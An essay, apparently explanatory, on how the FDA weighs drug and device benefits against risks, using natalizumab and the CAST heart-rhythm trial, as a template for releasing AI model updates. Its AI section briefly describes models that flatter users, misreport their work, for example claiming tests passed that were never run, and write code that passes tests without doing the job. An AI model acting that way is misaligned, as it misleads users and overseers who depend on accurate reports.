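# Benefit-risk weighing in drug and device approval as a template for releasing AI models

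## How medical regulators weigh benefit against harm, and how AI updates are released

Benefit-risk assessment means judging whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks under stated conditions of use, given the uncertainty about both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, makes this judgment for every new drug before deciding whether it may go on sale. The agency approves some products knowing they will seriously injure some users.

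Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar decision when they prepare a model update, a new version that replaces or joins one already in use. Suppose the new version solves more programming problems and answers medical questions better than the old one, but more often claims to have done work it has not done, or more often praises a user's bad plan. The company could release it to everyone, release it to only some users, hold it back, or retrain it and accept the delay. Every version has faults, so someone has to judge whether the gains in ability are large enough to justify accepting these. Drug and device regulators have made such decisions for decades, under a legal duty and with written reasons.

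### The legal standards for drugs and devices

US law forbids companies to market a new drug without FDA approval, and Congress listed the grounds for refusal in section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The FDA must refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe under the conditions of use in its proposed labeling, or if they fail to show that it is safe. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect the company claims for it. The company therefore bears the burden of proof on both safety and effectiveness.

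Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed. A controlled investigation typically compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment, to separate the drug's effect from what would have happened anyway. The FDA may accept a single such trial if confirmatory evidence supports it. In June 2026, the agency issued new draft guidance on how companies can meet the substantial evidence requirement. AMR.Solutions' *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) compares this draft with the one from December 2019.

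A company meets the safety half of the standard by showing that its drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA could not approve any drug if "safe" meant harmless. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, explains that safety depends on this comparison because all drugs can have adverse effects.

Under this reading, effectiveness is a requirement that other advantages cannot offset. A harmless drug with no proven effect fails, and the FDA says that even good data on patients' willingness to accept the risks would not make up for missing evidence that the drug works. The FDA also approves a drug only for an indication, meaning a condition and a group of patients, so the same compound could pass for people with advanced cancer and fail for people with a mild rash.

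Congress wrote benefit-risk weighing for medical devices into law. Section 360c of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* sorts devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Before selling a device in the highest class, which includes many that sustain life, a company has to provide "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The FDA judges safety and effectiveness by weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the benefits have to outweigh the risks when adequate directions and warnings accompany the device, so the agency is in effect judging the device and its instructions together. Many lower-risk devices instead reach the market through comparison with a predicate device, a legally marketed device that serves as the baseline.

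The evidence for a device can be more varied than the evidence for a drug. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) notes that engineers can run some implants to failure and simulate many years of use, whereas a clinical study usually follows patients for a limited time. Reviewers may then learn more about long-term performance from laboratory results than from the clinical trial. The agency generally weighs benefits and risks that have scientific support and leaves out purely theoretical ones.

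The same guidance gives a hypothetical example of a permanent implant for a severe, chronic condition in patients for whom every other treatment has failed. In the trial, all participants receive the implant, but doctors switch it on in only half of them. The results suggest a patient has a 75% chance of substantial benefit. The operation carries a 1% chance of death, and other harmful events after implantation are rare (under 3%). Nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond the one year of follow-up or how to predict which patients will benefit. The FDA writes that it would probably approve this device, citing the impressive relief of symptoms, the lack of alternatives, the patients who told the company they would take the chance, and the option of limiting the operation to specially trained surgeons.

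The agency never converts deaths and relief into a common unit. The same percentages would presumably lead it to refuse approval if the condition were mild and several good treatments existed.

### The Benefit-Risk Framework

For drugs, FDA reviewers set out this kind of reasoning in a table called the Benefit-Risk Framework, which has four rows, two columns and a concluding summary.

In the first row, "Analysis of Condition", reviewers describe how common the disease is, how it progresses, how often it disables or kills, and which of its effects matter most to patients. In the second row, "Current Treatment Options", they record the treatments patients can already get, including non-drug treatments and drugs that doctors prescribe outside their approved indications, and the patients for whom these options fail. The FDA calls this information the therapeutic context. It comes before the discussion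 of the drug because reviewers cannot judge how much a risk such as a 1-in-1,000 chance of liver failure should count until they know what the patient faces without the drug.

The "Benefit" row begins with the quality of the trials and what they measured. Investigators often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement they expect to predict the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Reviewers consider how well the measurement predicts something patients care about. They report the size of the effect with its margin of error, how long it lasts, and how it varies among patients, since a minority may live much longer even when the average benefit is modest. They also consider whether the result will hold for people who were underrepresented in the trials, such as older patients with several illnesses.

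Under "Risk and Risk Management", reviewers assess adverse events, which are harmful occurrences during use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Reviewers therefore have to judge causation as well as frequency. They consider how severe each harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether doctors can foresee, monitor or prevent it. They also consider that ordinary clinics may monitor patients less closely than trial investigators did, and that some people may misuse the drug. This row includes the proposed precautions too, because reviewers ultimately weigh the harm that remains after doctors have applied them. The FDA treats a precaution that no trial has tested as a separate uncertainty.

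In every row, reviewers enter the findings and the gaps under "Evidence and Uncertainties", and what they infer and why it matters under "Conclusions and Reasons". Separating the two lets a reader see whether two reviewers disagree about what a trial found or about how much that finding matters. Any row can include uncertainty, even the one on the disease. If doctors do not know how fast a rare disorder advances untreated, they will struggle to say how much a drug has slowed it.

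Reviewers take up some considerations only in the concluding summary, where they bring the rows together. Harms may appear within weeks, while benefits may take years. The patients most likely to be harmed may also be the most likely to benefit, in which case excluding them would lose much of the drug's benefit. Reviewers also consider whether patients can feel the drug working or have to trust that it is.

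The framework has no scores or weights. Jim Smith, speaking as director of the FDA's Office of New Drug Policy, said on the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that there is "no set formula" because each case is different. The FDA describes the weighing as inevitably qualitative and subjective. Companies may submit numerical analyses, such as a model that combines trial results with the trade-offs patients say they would make. The agency considers these analyses, but they don't determine its decision.

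This is a limitation because two reviewers could enter the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, and the framework would not show which was wrong. A formula would look more rigorous, but someone would still have to choose its weights, and outsiders might find that choice harder to see than reasons written out in a paragraph.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, puts somewhat more emphasis on numbers than the FDA does. Its scientific committee recommends a medicine only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the European Commission then makes the formal decision. EMA assessors write a structured narrative much like the FDA's and add an effects table. The table lists the main favourable and unfavourable effects together, with the size of each in the treated and control groups and a note on the strength of the evidence. The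 EMA has also explored formal decision analysis, in which assessors assign each effect a numerical weight, but it does not routinely base its recommendations on this method. The FDA includes effects tables among the tools that companies may use but does not require them.

### From the 2012 statute to the 2023 guidance

In the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, Congress required the FDA to use a structured framework for assessing the benefits and risks of drugs. Congress wanted reviewers to consider these in a balanced and consistent way and to communicate them better. The framework changed how the FDA organizes and explains its decisions, but Congress specified that it does not alter the criteria for approving a drug.

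The FDA developed its benefit-risk framework over about a decade, largely through commitments tied to the user-fee program, under which drug companies help pay for the review of their applications. In 2013 it published a first plan, and its center for vaccines and other biological products added the framework to its review template. The drug center did the same in 2015. Meanwhile, Congress had begun pressing for more attention to patients' own accounts of their diseases and treatments, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required the FDA to explain how it would use such data. According to the FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making*, comments from industry, patients and researchers at a public meeting in May 2019 informed a draft guidance. The final version appeared in October 2023.

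The FDA seems not to have replaced its October 2023 guidance on the subject, which it was still posting in March 2026. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the FDA drug center's list of documents planned for the year, includes no revision, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which has entries up to October 20, 2026, lists no successor. The agency issued drafts on related subjects in 2026: one on patient preference studies in February, one on weighing the benefits and risks of opioid painkillers in May, and the June draft on evidence of effectiveness. The 2023 guidance doesn't bind the FDA or companies, and companies can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

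### When the FDA accepts a serious risk

The assessment is easy when a drug has clear benefits and no serious risks. For harder cases, the FDA gives six examples of circumstances that may support approval despite a serious risk, though none guarantees approval.

- The drug directly and meaningfully improves the most important outcomes of a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It has a specific, important advantage over available treatments, for example because it works in patients whom they do not help.
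- Doctors, pharmacies or others can take adequate measures to reduce the risk once the drug is on sale.
- Its benefits outweigh its risks in an identifiable group of patients, though perhaps not in a broader population, and the FDA can restrict the indication to that group.
- A lower dose preserves a meaningful benefit with a more acceptable risk.
- Patients and doctors can tell early whether the drug is helping, so that people who gain nothing from it can stop.

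Most of these change who is exposed to the risk, at what dose and for how long, and have little to do with the size of the benefit. Because of them, the FDA seldom has to choose simply between approving and rejecting a product. It can require a warning, narrow the indication, order further studies, or restrict distribution, which means approving the product on condition that prescribers, pharmacies or patients meet set safety requirements. The legal instrument for such conditions is a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy.

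The agency is less tolerant of serious risks when a drug is meant to prevent disease in people who may be healthy, largely because fewer of them stand to benefit. For example, a preventive drug might halve deaths from a disease that would otherwise kill 1 in 1,000 healthy people over ten years. Among 10,000 people who take it, the drug would save 5 lives, but if it also caused a fatal reaction in 1 person in 1,000, it would kill 10. If a drug with the same effect and the same fatal reaction were given to 10,000 patients whose disease kills 300 in every 1,000, it would save roughly 1,500 lives and still kill about 10.

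More generally, let $p$ be the share of people who would suffer the bad outcome untreated, $r$ the fraction of those outcomes that the drug prevents, and $h$ the share who suffer an equally grave side effect. The drug does net good only if

$$p \times r > h.$$

In healthy people $p$ is usually small, so even a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. Real assessments are more complicated because the harms and benefits are seldom equally serious, and when a side effect is rare, reviewers rarely know $h$ precisely.

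Similarly, when safer treatments exist, patients can take one of those instead, so a new drug's benefit is only what it adds beyond them, while any extra risk still counts in full. The FDA's Smith described the extreme case, in which many healthy people take a medicine for symptoms that would have gone away by themselves.

The amount of uncertainty the FDA will accept also depends on context. For a serious disease without good treatments, it may accept greater uncertainty about benefit or risk, and for rare diseases it may accept smaller trials, though the company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works. It is unlikely to accept as much uncertainty for a minor condition that has other treatments. In some cases it also considers risks to people other than the patient. When it reviews an opioid painkiller, for example, it considers the risk that others in the household will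 misuse the drug or take it by accident.

### The population and the individual patient

The FDA judges a drug for the intended patient population as a whole, while a doctor and patient decide for one person, and the agency acknowledges that these judgments can conflict. It may refuse approval because it concludes that serious adverse events across the population would outweigh the benefits, even though some patients would knowingly have accepted the risk. This can happen when the benefit is small or varies widely among patients, and nobody can predict or prevent a serious, irreversible harm.

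The FDA prefers to identify which patients benefit. If a blood test or a patient's history shows who stands to benefit most or faces the least risk, the agency can approve the drug for those patients, describe the differences in the labeling, and leave the individual decision to patients and doctors. Without such a marker, it gives priority to the population as a whole.

A good argument for this is that a patient who insists on an unpromising drug often has no better information than the FDA about whether it will help. But patients can also differ in what they value. Someone who can no longer walk may reasonably accept a risk of death that another person with the same diagnosis would not, and no blood test will reveal that difference. For such a patient, the lack of a predictive marker is a weak reason for refusal. The FDA partly accounts for these differences by considering evidence about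 patients' preferences and giving a benefit more weight when patients call it important, but it will not approve a drug that it expects to do more harm than good in the population as a whole.

In its device guidance, the FDA makes somewhat more allowance for individual patients' willingness to accept risk. It recognizes that some reasonable patients will tolerate a very high risk for a probable benefit, and it uses the term "unreasonable risk" only for risks that no set of reasonable patients would be willing to endure. Disagreement among patients is therefore not by itself a ground for refusing a device. Reviewers still weigh probable benefits against probable risks, so a patient's willingness to accept the risk does not entitle them to the device.

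The FDA also revisits its judgments. Postmarket monitoring, the collection of evidence on benefits and harms after a product is on sale, can reveal adverse events too rare to appear in trials or show that doctors use a drug differently than the agency expected. Reviewers may then work through the framework again and change the warnings, restrictions or required studies, and occasionally a drug leaves the market. Under the U.S. Code, the government must withdraw approval, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe or that its safety is no longer established. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health.

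### How developers train, test and release a model update

No US agency has to find that a general-purpose AI model works, or that its benefits outweigh its risks, before a company releases it. The developer decides whether to release the model after a process that somewhat resembles drug development but is usually much faster.

The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then shape its behaviour in a stage called post-training. In one common procedure, people or other models rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers, for instance by running code against tests, and training favours whatever passes. An update may be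 a new model or an existing one after more post-training.

Either procedure can make a model more capable and less trustworthy at once, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, and code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including behaviour that nobody intended to reward. The same parameters produce a model's behaviour on every subject, so a change meant to improve its programming may also alter its replies to someone asking about a divorce. Developers have to test for such side effects because they cannot reliably detect them by inspecting the parameters.

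Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Examples include a model abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, or praising a user's plan to stop taking a necessary medicine.

Honesty is harder to define. It concerns whether what a model tells users matches the information it has, including information about its own work and how certain its answer is. A model that gives a wrong answer because its training data is outdated has made an error, but a model that reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them is being dishonest. Sycophancy and dishonesty often occur together, but a model can flatter someone without saying anything false, by leaving out the obvious objection, and it can misreport its work without flattering anyone.

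Before a release, developers typically run the new version and the previous one through the same evaluations and compare the scores to find regressions, which are behaviours that measure worse in the new version. Employees and outside testers also try the new version by hand, partly to catch problems that the standard tests miss, because a regression can be found only in a behaviour that someone thought to examine. The company then decides which results are launch-blocking, meaning serious enough to stop the release.

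Developers may also run an A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users receive the new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. As in a clinical trial, random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the version they use and any chance differences. The measurement is more often the weak point. A company can easily count how many users press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. These counts are surrogate endpoints for whether the model served its users well, and a flattering model could score higher on them while serving its users worse.

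If the company goes ahead, it often widens access in stages and watches for complaints and unusual patterns of use. If it has kept the old version available, it can restore it, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, too flattering. For a major release, developers commonly publish a report on the model's tests and known faults, called a system card or, by some developers, a model card. The card partly resembles both a drug's labeling and the reviews that the FDA publishes, but the company selling the model has usually chosen most of the tests, judged the results and written the report.

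## Natalizumab: a fatal side effect accepted under restrictions

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a disease in which immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Patients with the relapsing form have attacks, called relapses, of symptoms such as double vision, numbness or weak legs. The symptoms often improve, but disability can build up over the years. Natalizumab, an antibody that Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, attaches to white blood cells and stops them from moving from the bloodstream into inflamed tissue. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks.

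The FDA approved natalizumab for relapsing MS in November 2004. In February 2005 the companies withdrew it and the FDA halted the clinical trials because trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection by the JC virus. Most people catch this virus in childhood without noticing. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) describes how the virus attacks the cells that make the nerves' insulation, typically in people with weakened immune defences. PML usually leads to death or severe disability. Two trial patients with MS and one with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, developed PML, and two of the three died.

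In June 2006 the FDA let natalizumab back on the market under restrictions. An official called this one of the "very rare cases" of its kind, and the agency acknowledged that there would be more deaths (FDAnews, 2006). The agency had to judge how many such deaths the benefit could justify, and it had three cases from which to estimate the risk.

### The benefit and the risk in numbers

The clearest evidence of benefit came from the AFFIRM trial, in which investigators randomly assigned 942 patients with relapsing MS to natalizumab (627) or placebo (315) for more than two years. Polman and colleagues (2006), in *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis*, reported that the drug cut the rate of relapses by 68% at one year. Over two years, disability worsened and stayed worse in 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% of those on placebo. According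 to *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's US label as revised in March 2025, patients on natalizumab averaged 0.22 relapses per year over the two years, compared with 0.67 for those on placebo, and 67% had no relapses, compared with 41% on placebo.

To estimate the risk of PML, investigators went back to 3,417 people who had recently taken natalizumab in trials for MS, Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis. Of these, 3,116 came in for an evaluation that included an examination and a brain scan. Yousry, Major, Ryschkewitsch and colleagues (2006) reported in *Evaluation of patients treated with natalizumab for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* that an expert panel reviewed 44 suspicious cases, ruled out PML in 43 and lacked the data to decide on one. The only confirmed cases were the three already known, a rate of 1.0 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.2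 to 2.8). The patients had received about 18 monthly doses on average.

Doctors often turn such percentages into a number needed to treat (NNT), meaning how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit who otherwise would not have. It is one divided by the difference in risk between the two groups. For lasting worsening of disability in AFFIRM,

$$\text{NNT} = \frac{1}{0.29 - 0.17} \approx 8.$$

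The number needed to harm (NNH) is the same calculation for a side effect. Assuming that almost none of these patients would have developed PML without the drug, it is

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{0.001} = 1{,}000.$$

Among 1,000 patients, natalizumab would spare about 120 from lasting worsening over two years and cause PML in about 1 over a slightly shorter period.

The NNT and NNH are both uncertain. The relative reduction in disability could plausibly have been from 23% to 57%, which puts the NNT between roughly 15 and 6. The interval for PML puts the NNH between about 360 and 5,000. Even at the unfavourable end of both ranges, of every 1,000 patients treated, the drug would spare about 67 from disability and give about 2.8 PML, a ratio of 24 to 1.

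### What the two numbers leave out

The ratio of 120 to 1 does not account for the difference in severity between the two outcomes. PML often kills, while "worsening" in AFFIRM meant a rise, lasting 12 weeks, of at least one point on a standard disability scale, or 1.5 points for patients who started at zero. On these figures, natalizumab does net good unless a case of PML is more than 120 times as bad as a case of lasting worsening, a comparison that trial data cannot settle.

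The measured benefit also depends on how long worsening must last to count. According to *Epoch Analysis of On-Treatment Disability Progression Events over Time*, natalizumab reduced worsening by 42% when the threshold was three months and by 54% when it was six. Neither the NNT nor the NNH covers the drug's other effects, such as allergic reactions, which 9% of patients had on natalizumab and 4% on placebo. That difference gives a separate NNH of 20, for a much milder harm.

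A more serious omission is that AFFIRM compared natalizumab with placebo, while patients in 2006 could already take other MS drugs. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* described natalizumab as about twice as effective as those drugs at preventing relapses. If that is right, patients could have had roughly half of its effect on relapses from an older drug, without the risk of PML. In a second trial, SENTINEL, all patients took interferon beta-1a, an older drug on which they had already relapsed, and half also received natalizumab. Disability worsened in 23% of those on both drugs and 29% of those on interferon alone, for an NNT of about 17. One of the letters printed as *Natalizumab for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (*The New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006) compared the two trials and argued that calling natalizumab "a potent treatment" might be too optimistic.

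An average NNT also combines patients who benefit by different amounts. *Clinical effects of natalizumab on multiple sclerosis appear early in treatment course* reports that in the first three months of AFFIRM, natalizumab lowered the yearly relapse rate from 0.71 to 0.30 across all patients. In those with highly active disease, it lowered the rate from 0.94 to 0.30, a reduction about 1.5 times as large. *What Have Failed, Interrupted, and Withdrawn Antibody Therapies in Multiple Sclerosis Taught* describes a later trial, ASCEND, in 889 patients whose disability had been advancing steadily without relapses. Natalizumab slowed their loss of arm and hand function but had no effect on the trial's main measure of disability. There is therefore no meaningful NNT for that measure, though these patients still face the risk of PML.

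### Why trials miss rare harms

None of the 627 people who took natalizumab alone in AFFIRM developed PML, and both of the MS patients who did had taken it with interferon. But 627 people are too few to show that natalizumab is safe when taken alone.

Suppose each patient independently has a probability $p$ of some harm. The chance that none of $n$ patients suffers it is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly take as the upper limit the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher risk would probably have produced at least one case:

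$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

AFFIRM had no cases of PML among 627 patients treated with natalizumab. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk was therefore 3/627, or about 1 in 209. That is almost five times the risk of about 1 in 1,000 that Yousry and colleagues later estimated. If the true risk was exactly 1 in 1,000, a trial of this size had a 53% chance of showing no cases. Investigators would need about 3,000 treated patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

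The rule also assumes that investigators follow patients long enough for the harm to appear and recognize it when it does. Once someone suspected PML, the harm was relatively easy to recognize. The infection almost never occurs in people with healthy immune systems, so three cases were enough to implicate the drug. If natalizumab had instead caused one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients, the extra cases would have been hard to tell from the heart attacks that happen anyway, and the drug might have stayed on sale with the harm unnoticed.

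### The decision in 2006

The FDA had not yet adopted its Benefit-Risk Framework, but it weighed much the same factors: a disabling disease, other drugs that did not work for everyone, a large measured benefit, and a rare harm that doctors could neither predict nor treat. In March 2006 it consulted an advisory committee of outside experts, who voted unanimously for the drug's return. Many of the people with MS who spoke at the committee's public hearing said they would accept the risk, but patients who choose to speak at a hearing may differ from those who don't. The FDA later used surveys of patient preferences to get a more representative picture.

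FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, dated June 5, 2006, acknowledges two large gaps in the agency's knowledge: whether the risk would be lower in patients who took natalizumab alone, and whether it would grow with longer treatment. In the US National Institutes of Health news release *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), Eugene Major, who chaired the expert panel, similarly cautioned that researchers could not be certain that the patients they had cleared would stay free of PML.

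The FDA responded to these gaps by narrowing the drug's use. It approved natalizumab only for relapsing MS and only without other immune-modifying drugs, for patients whom other treatments had failed or who could not tolerate them. It also accepted the committee's advice to register every patient. The FDA's *Tysabri Risk Minimization Action Plan* sets out the restricted distribution program, called TOUCH.

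A doctor who wanted to prescribe natalizumab had to register, confirm from symptoms and scans that the patient had relapsing MS, explain the risk of PML, and sign an enrollment form with the patient. Patients had to agree to report new symptoms. Only registered pharmacies could dispense the drug, and only to registered infusion centers. Before every infusion, staff checked that the patient was authorized, gave them a written guide to the risks and time to read it, and went through a checklist. The doctor examined the patient after three and six months, then every six months, and decided each time whether to continue treatment. Biogen Idec had to send the FDA a report of every confirmed case of PML within 15 days.

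The restrictions did not prevent the infection. They were meant to keep the drug from people with less to gain, make sure that those who took it knew the danger, and catch PML early enough to stop treatment. It is still unclear whether early detection saves lives. Patients whose PML is found on a scan before symptoms appear do better than other PML patients, but according to the label, nobody knows whether that is because they stopped the drug sooner or because their disease was different to begin with.

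### How one average risk became several

The program also made it possible to count cases. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 42 cases worldwide by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. By then the estimated risk was 3.96 per 1,000 patients, about four times the 2006 figure and above its confidence interval. Yousry and colleagues had correctly calculated that interval to allow for chance in a group of patients who had taken about 18 doses, but it could not account for the risk to people who took the drug for several years.

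With more cases, researchers could look for what the affected patients had in common. In April 2011 the FDA added a warning about patients who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system (*Safety update on Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)*, 2011). In January 2012 it added another risk factor, a positive blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which indicates that the patient has been infected with it. *JC Polyomavirus (JCV) and Monoclonal Antibodies* summarizes 2012 work by Bloomgren and colleagues, who combined these two factors with length of treatment in a chart for sorting patients by risk.

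According to The Hospitalist, the FDA estimated in 2012 that patients with antibodies had a risk below 1 in 1,000 if they had been treated for less than two years and had not taken immunosuppressants beforehand. The risk rose to 11 in 1,000 for those who had been treated for more than two years and had taken immunosuppressants beforehand. The current label puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 for patients without antibodies, and about 45% of people with MS test negative.

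Newer estimates also use the strength of the antibody response, which laboratories express as an index. The figures below, from Biogen's *Tysabri (Natalizumab) Healthcare Professional Guide* (2026) for European doctors, are estimated cases of PML per 1,000 antibody-positive patients during each year of treatment. The first three columns of estimates are for patients who never took immunosuppressants.

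| Year of treatment | Index up to 0.9 | Index above 0.9, up to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 | Earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Over six years on natalizumab, the cumulative risk is about 2 in 1,000 for a patient with a low index and about 29 in 1,000 for a patient with a high index. An average of 4 in 1,000 is too high for the first patient and far too low for the second.

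Splitting patients by risk also changes the weighing. AFFIRM's benefit works out to about 60 patients per 1,000 spared a lasting one-point loss on the disability scale each year. If that rate held over time, which a two-year trial cannot establish, 1,000 patients with a high index in their sixth year would face 10 cases of PML in exchange for those 60. The break-even weight would fall from 120 to 6, and many people would surely consider PML more than six times as bad as the disability loss. For patients without antibodies in their first two years, the break-even weight rises to about 1,200. The drug is therefore a doubtful choice for the first group and an easy one for the second, but in 2006 neither patients nor their doctors could have known which group a patient belonged to.

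The sorting is imperfect. Each year 3 to 8% of antibody-negative patients turn positive, so doctors must repeat the test. Even in the highest-risk group in the table, 990 of 1,000 patients do not develop PML that year. The test also predicts only harm, so doctors still rely on how active the disease is to judge who will benefit.

Doctors now have other ways to lower the risk. Biogen recommends that they consider scanning high-risk patients every three to six months. Giving the drug about every six weeks instead of every four seems to be associated with less PML, although its effectiveness on that schedule is not established. The US label now gives lower risk figures than the FDA did in 2012 for broadly the same groups, for example 6 in 1,000, down from 11. The figures may have fallen because doctors moved the patients at greatest risk to other drugs once they had the test, but differences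 in the data could also explain the drop.

As the risks became clearer, the FDA stopped limiting natalizumab to MS patients whom other treatments had failed. The label leaves doctors to consider whether the expected benefit for each patient is enough to offset the risk of PML. The FDA kept the other conditions, so TOUCH still requires certified prescribers, signed enrollment forms and a decision every six months on whether to continue treatment.

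### Confining a known harm

These restrictions depend on several facts about natalizumab that make its risk easier to manage. In the US, patients can get it only at infusion centers, where staff can check every dose. The person at risk of PML is the patient who signed the form. A blood test can identify many of the patients at low risk, and doctors can judge reasonably well whose disease is active enough to make the drug worthwhile.

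A developer whose model update writes better code but more often misreports its own work could try something similar. It might offer the update only to professional programmers, tell them about the fault, and require them to accept the risk before using it. But it may have no equivalent of the antibody test to identify which users the false reports will mislead. Programmers who accept the risk may also pass the code on to employers or customers who were never asked. The release decision therefore depends on whether the developer can confine a known harm to the people who gain most from the model and have knowingly accepted the risk.

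## Heart-rhythm drugs that improved the measurement and raised deaths

Investigators testing natalizumab counted relapses and lasting disability, so the FDA could be fairly confident that the benefit it weighed against PML was real. Outcomes like these can take years to collect, so companies and doctors often rely on a surrogate endpoint instead. In the late 1980s, US doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to many heart patients because the drugs made their heartbeats more regular. When investigators counted deaths, they found more than twice as many among patients on the drugs as among those on placebo.

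### The case for suppressing irregular beats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and leaves a scar. Many survivors have premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers and often cause no symptoms. Doctors can count them with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder the patient wears for about a day.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public registration, sets out the reasoning of the time. About 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. Roughly half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm had failed. Patients with frequent premature beats were more likely to die, even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped. Encainide and flecainide suppressed premature beats very effectively, so it seemed they should prevent sudden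 deaths.

There were already reasons to doubt the theory. Beta-blockers, an older class of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the rhythm, so the benefit may have come from one of those. No trial of any other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, and several showed no trend toward one. Supporters could reply that these trials were small, had enrolled patients without frequent premature beats, and might have used the wrong drugs or doses. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study of 500 patients from 1982 to 1986, but it was too small to show whether the drugs affected survival.

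By then the FDA had begun to approve the drugs, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986. According to *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* (1989), in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, both were approved for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Neither was approved for patients without symptoms. Pharmacies filled 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, and by April 1989 about 200,000 people were taking them. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises* reported that FDA officials believed most of these people had arrhythmias that were not life-threatening. The cardiologist James Maloney complained in an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), that advertisements to doctors had played down the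 drugs' known tendency to cause arrhythmias.

### The trial and its early end

The institute began the full trial, CAST, in June 1987. It planned to enroll 4,400 heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none, and whose hearts pumped less blood than normal.

Before assigning anyone to a group, the investigators gave every patient active drugs in a run-in period, adjusting the drug and dose. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's summary, patients could continue only if they tolerated the drug and it cut premature beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had met this standard. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors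 which. Most received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and 272 received moricizine or its placebo.

The run-in favored the theory, because everyone who went on to take encainide or flecainide had already responded to the drug. A failure to suppress the beats therefore could not explain a bad result.

In April 1989 an independent monitoring board examined the interim data and advised the investigators to stop both drugs. *Preliminary report* (1989) presented the figures that August in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. Nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

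The number needed to harm was therefore

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{0.077 - 0.030} \approx 21.$$

For every 1,000 patients treated, the two drugs caused about 47 extra deaths in ten months. About 30 in 1,000 died on placebo, so even a drug that prevented all of those deaths would have had a smaller effect on mortality.

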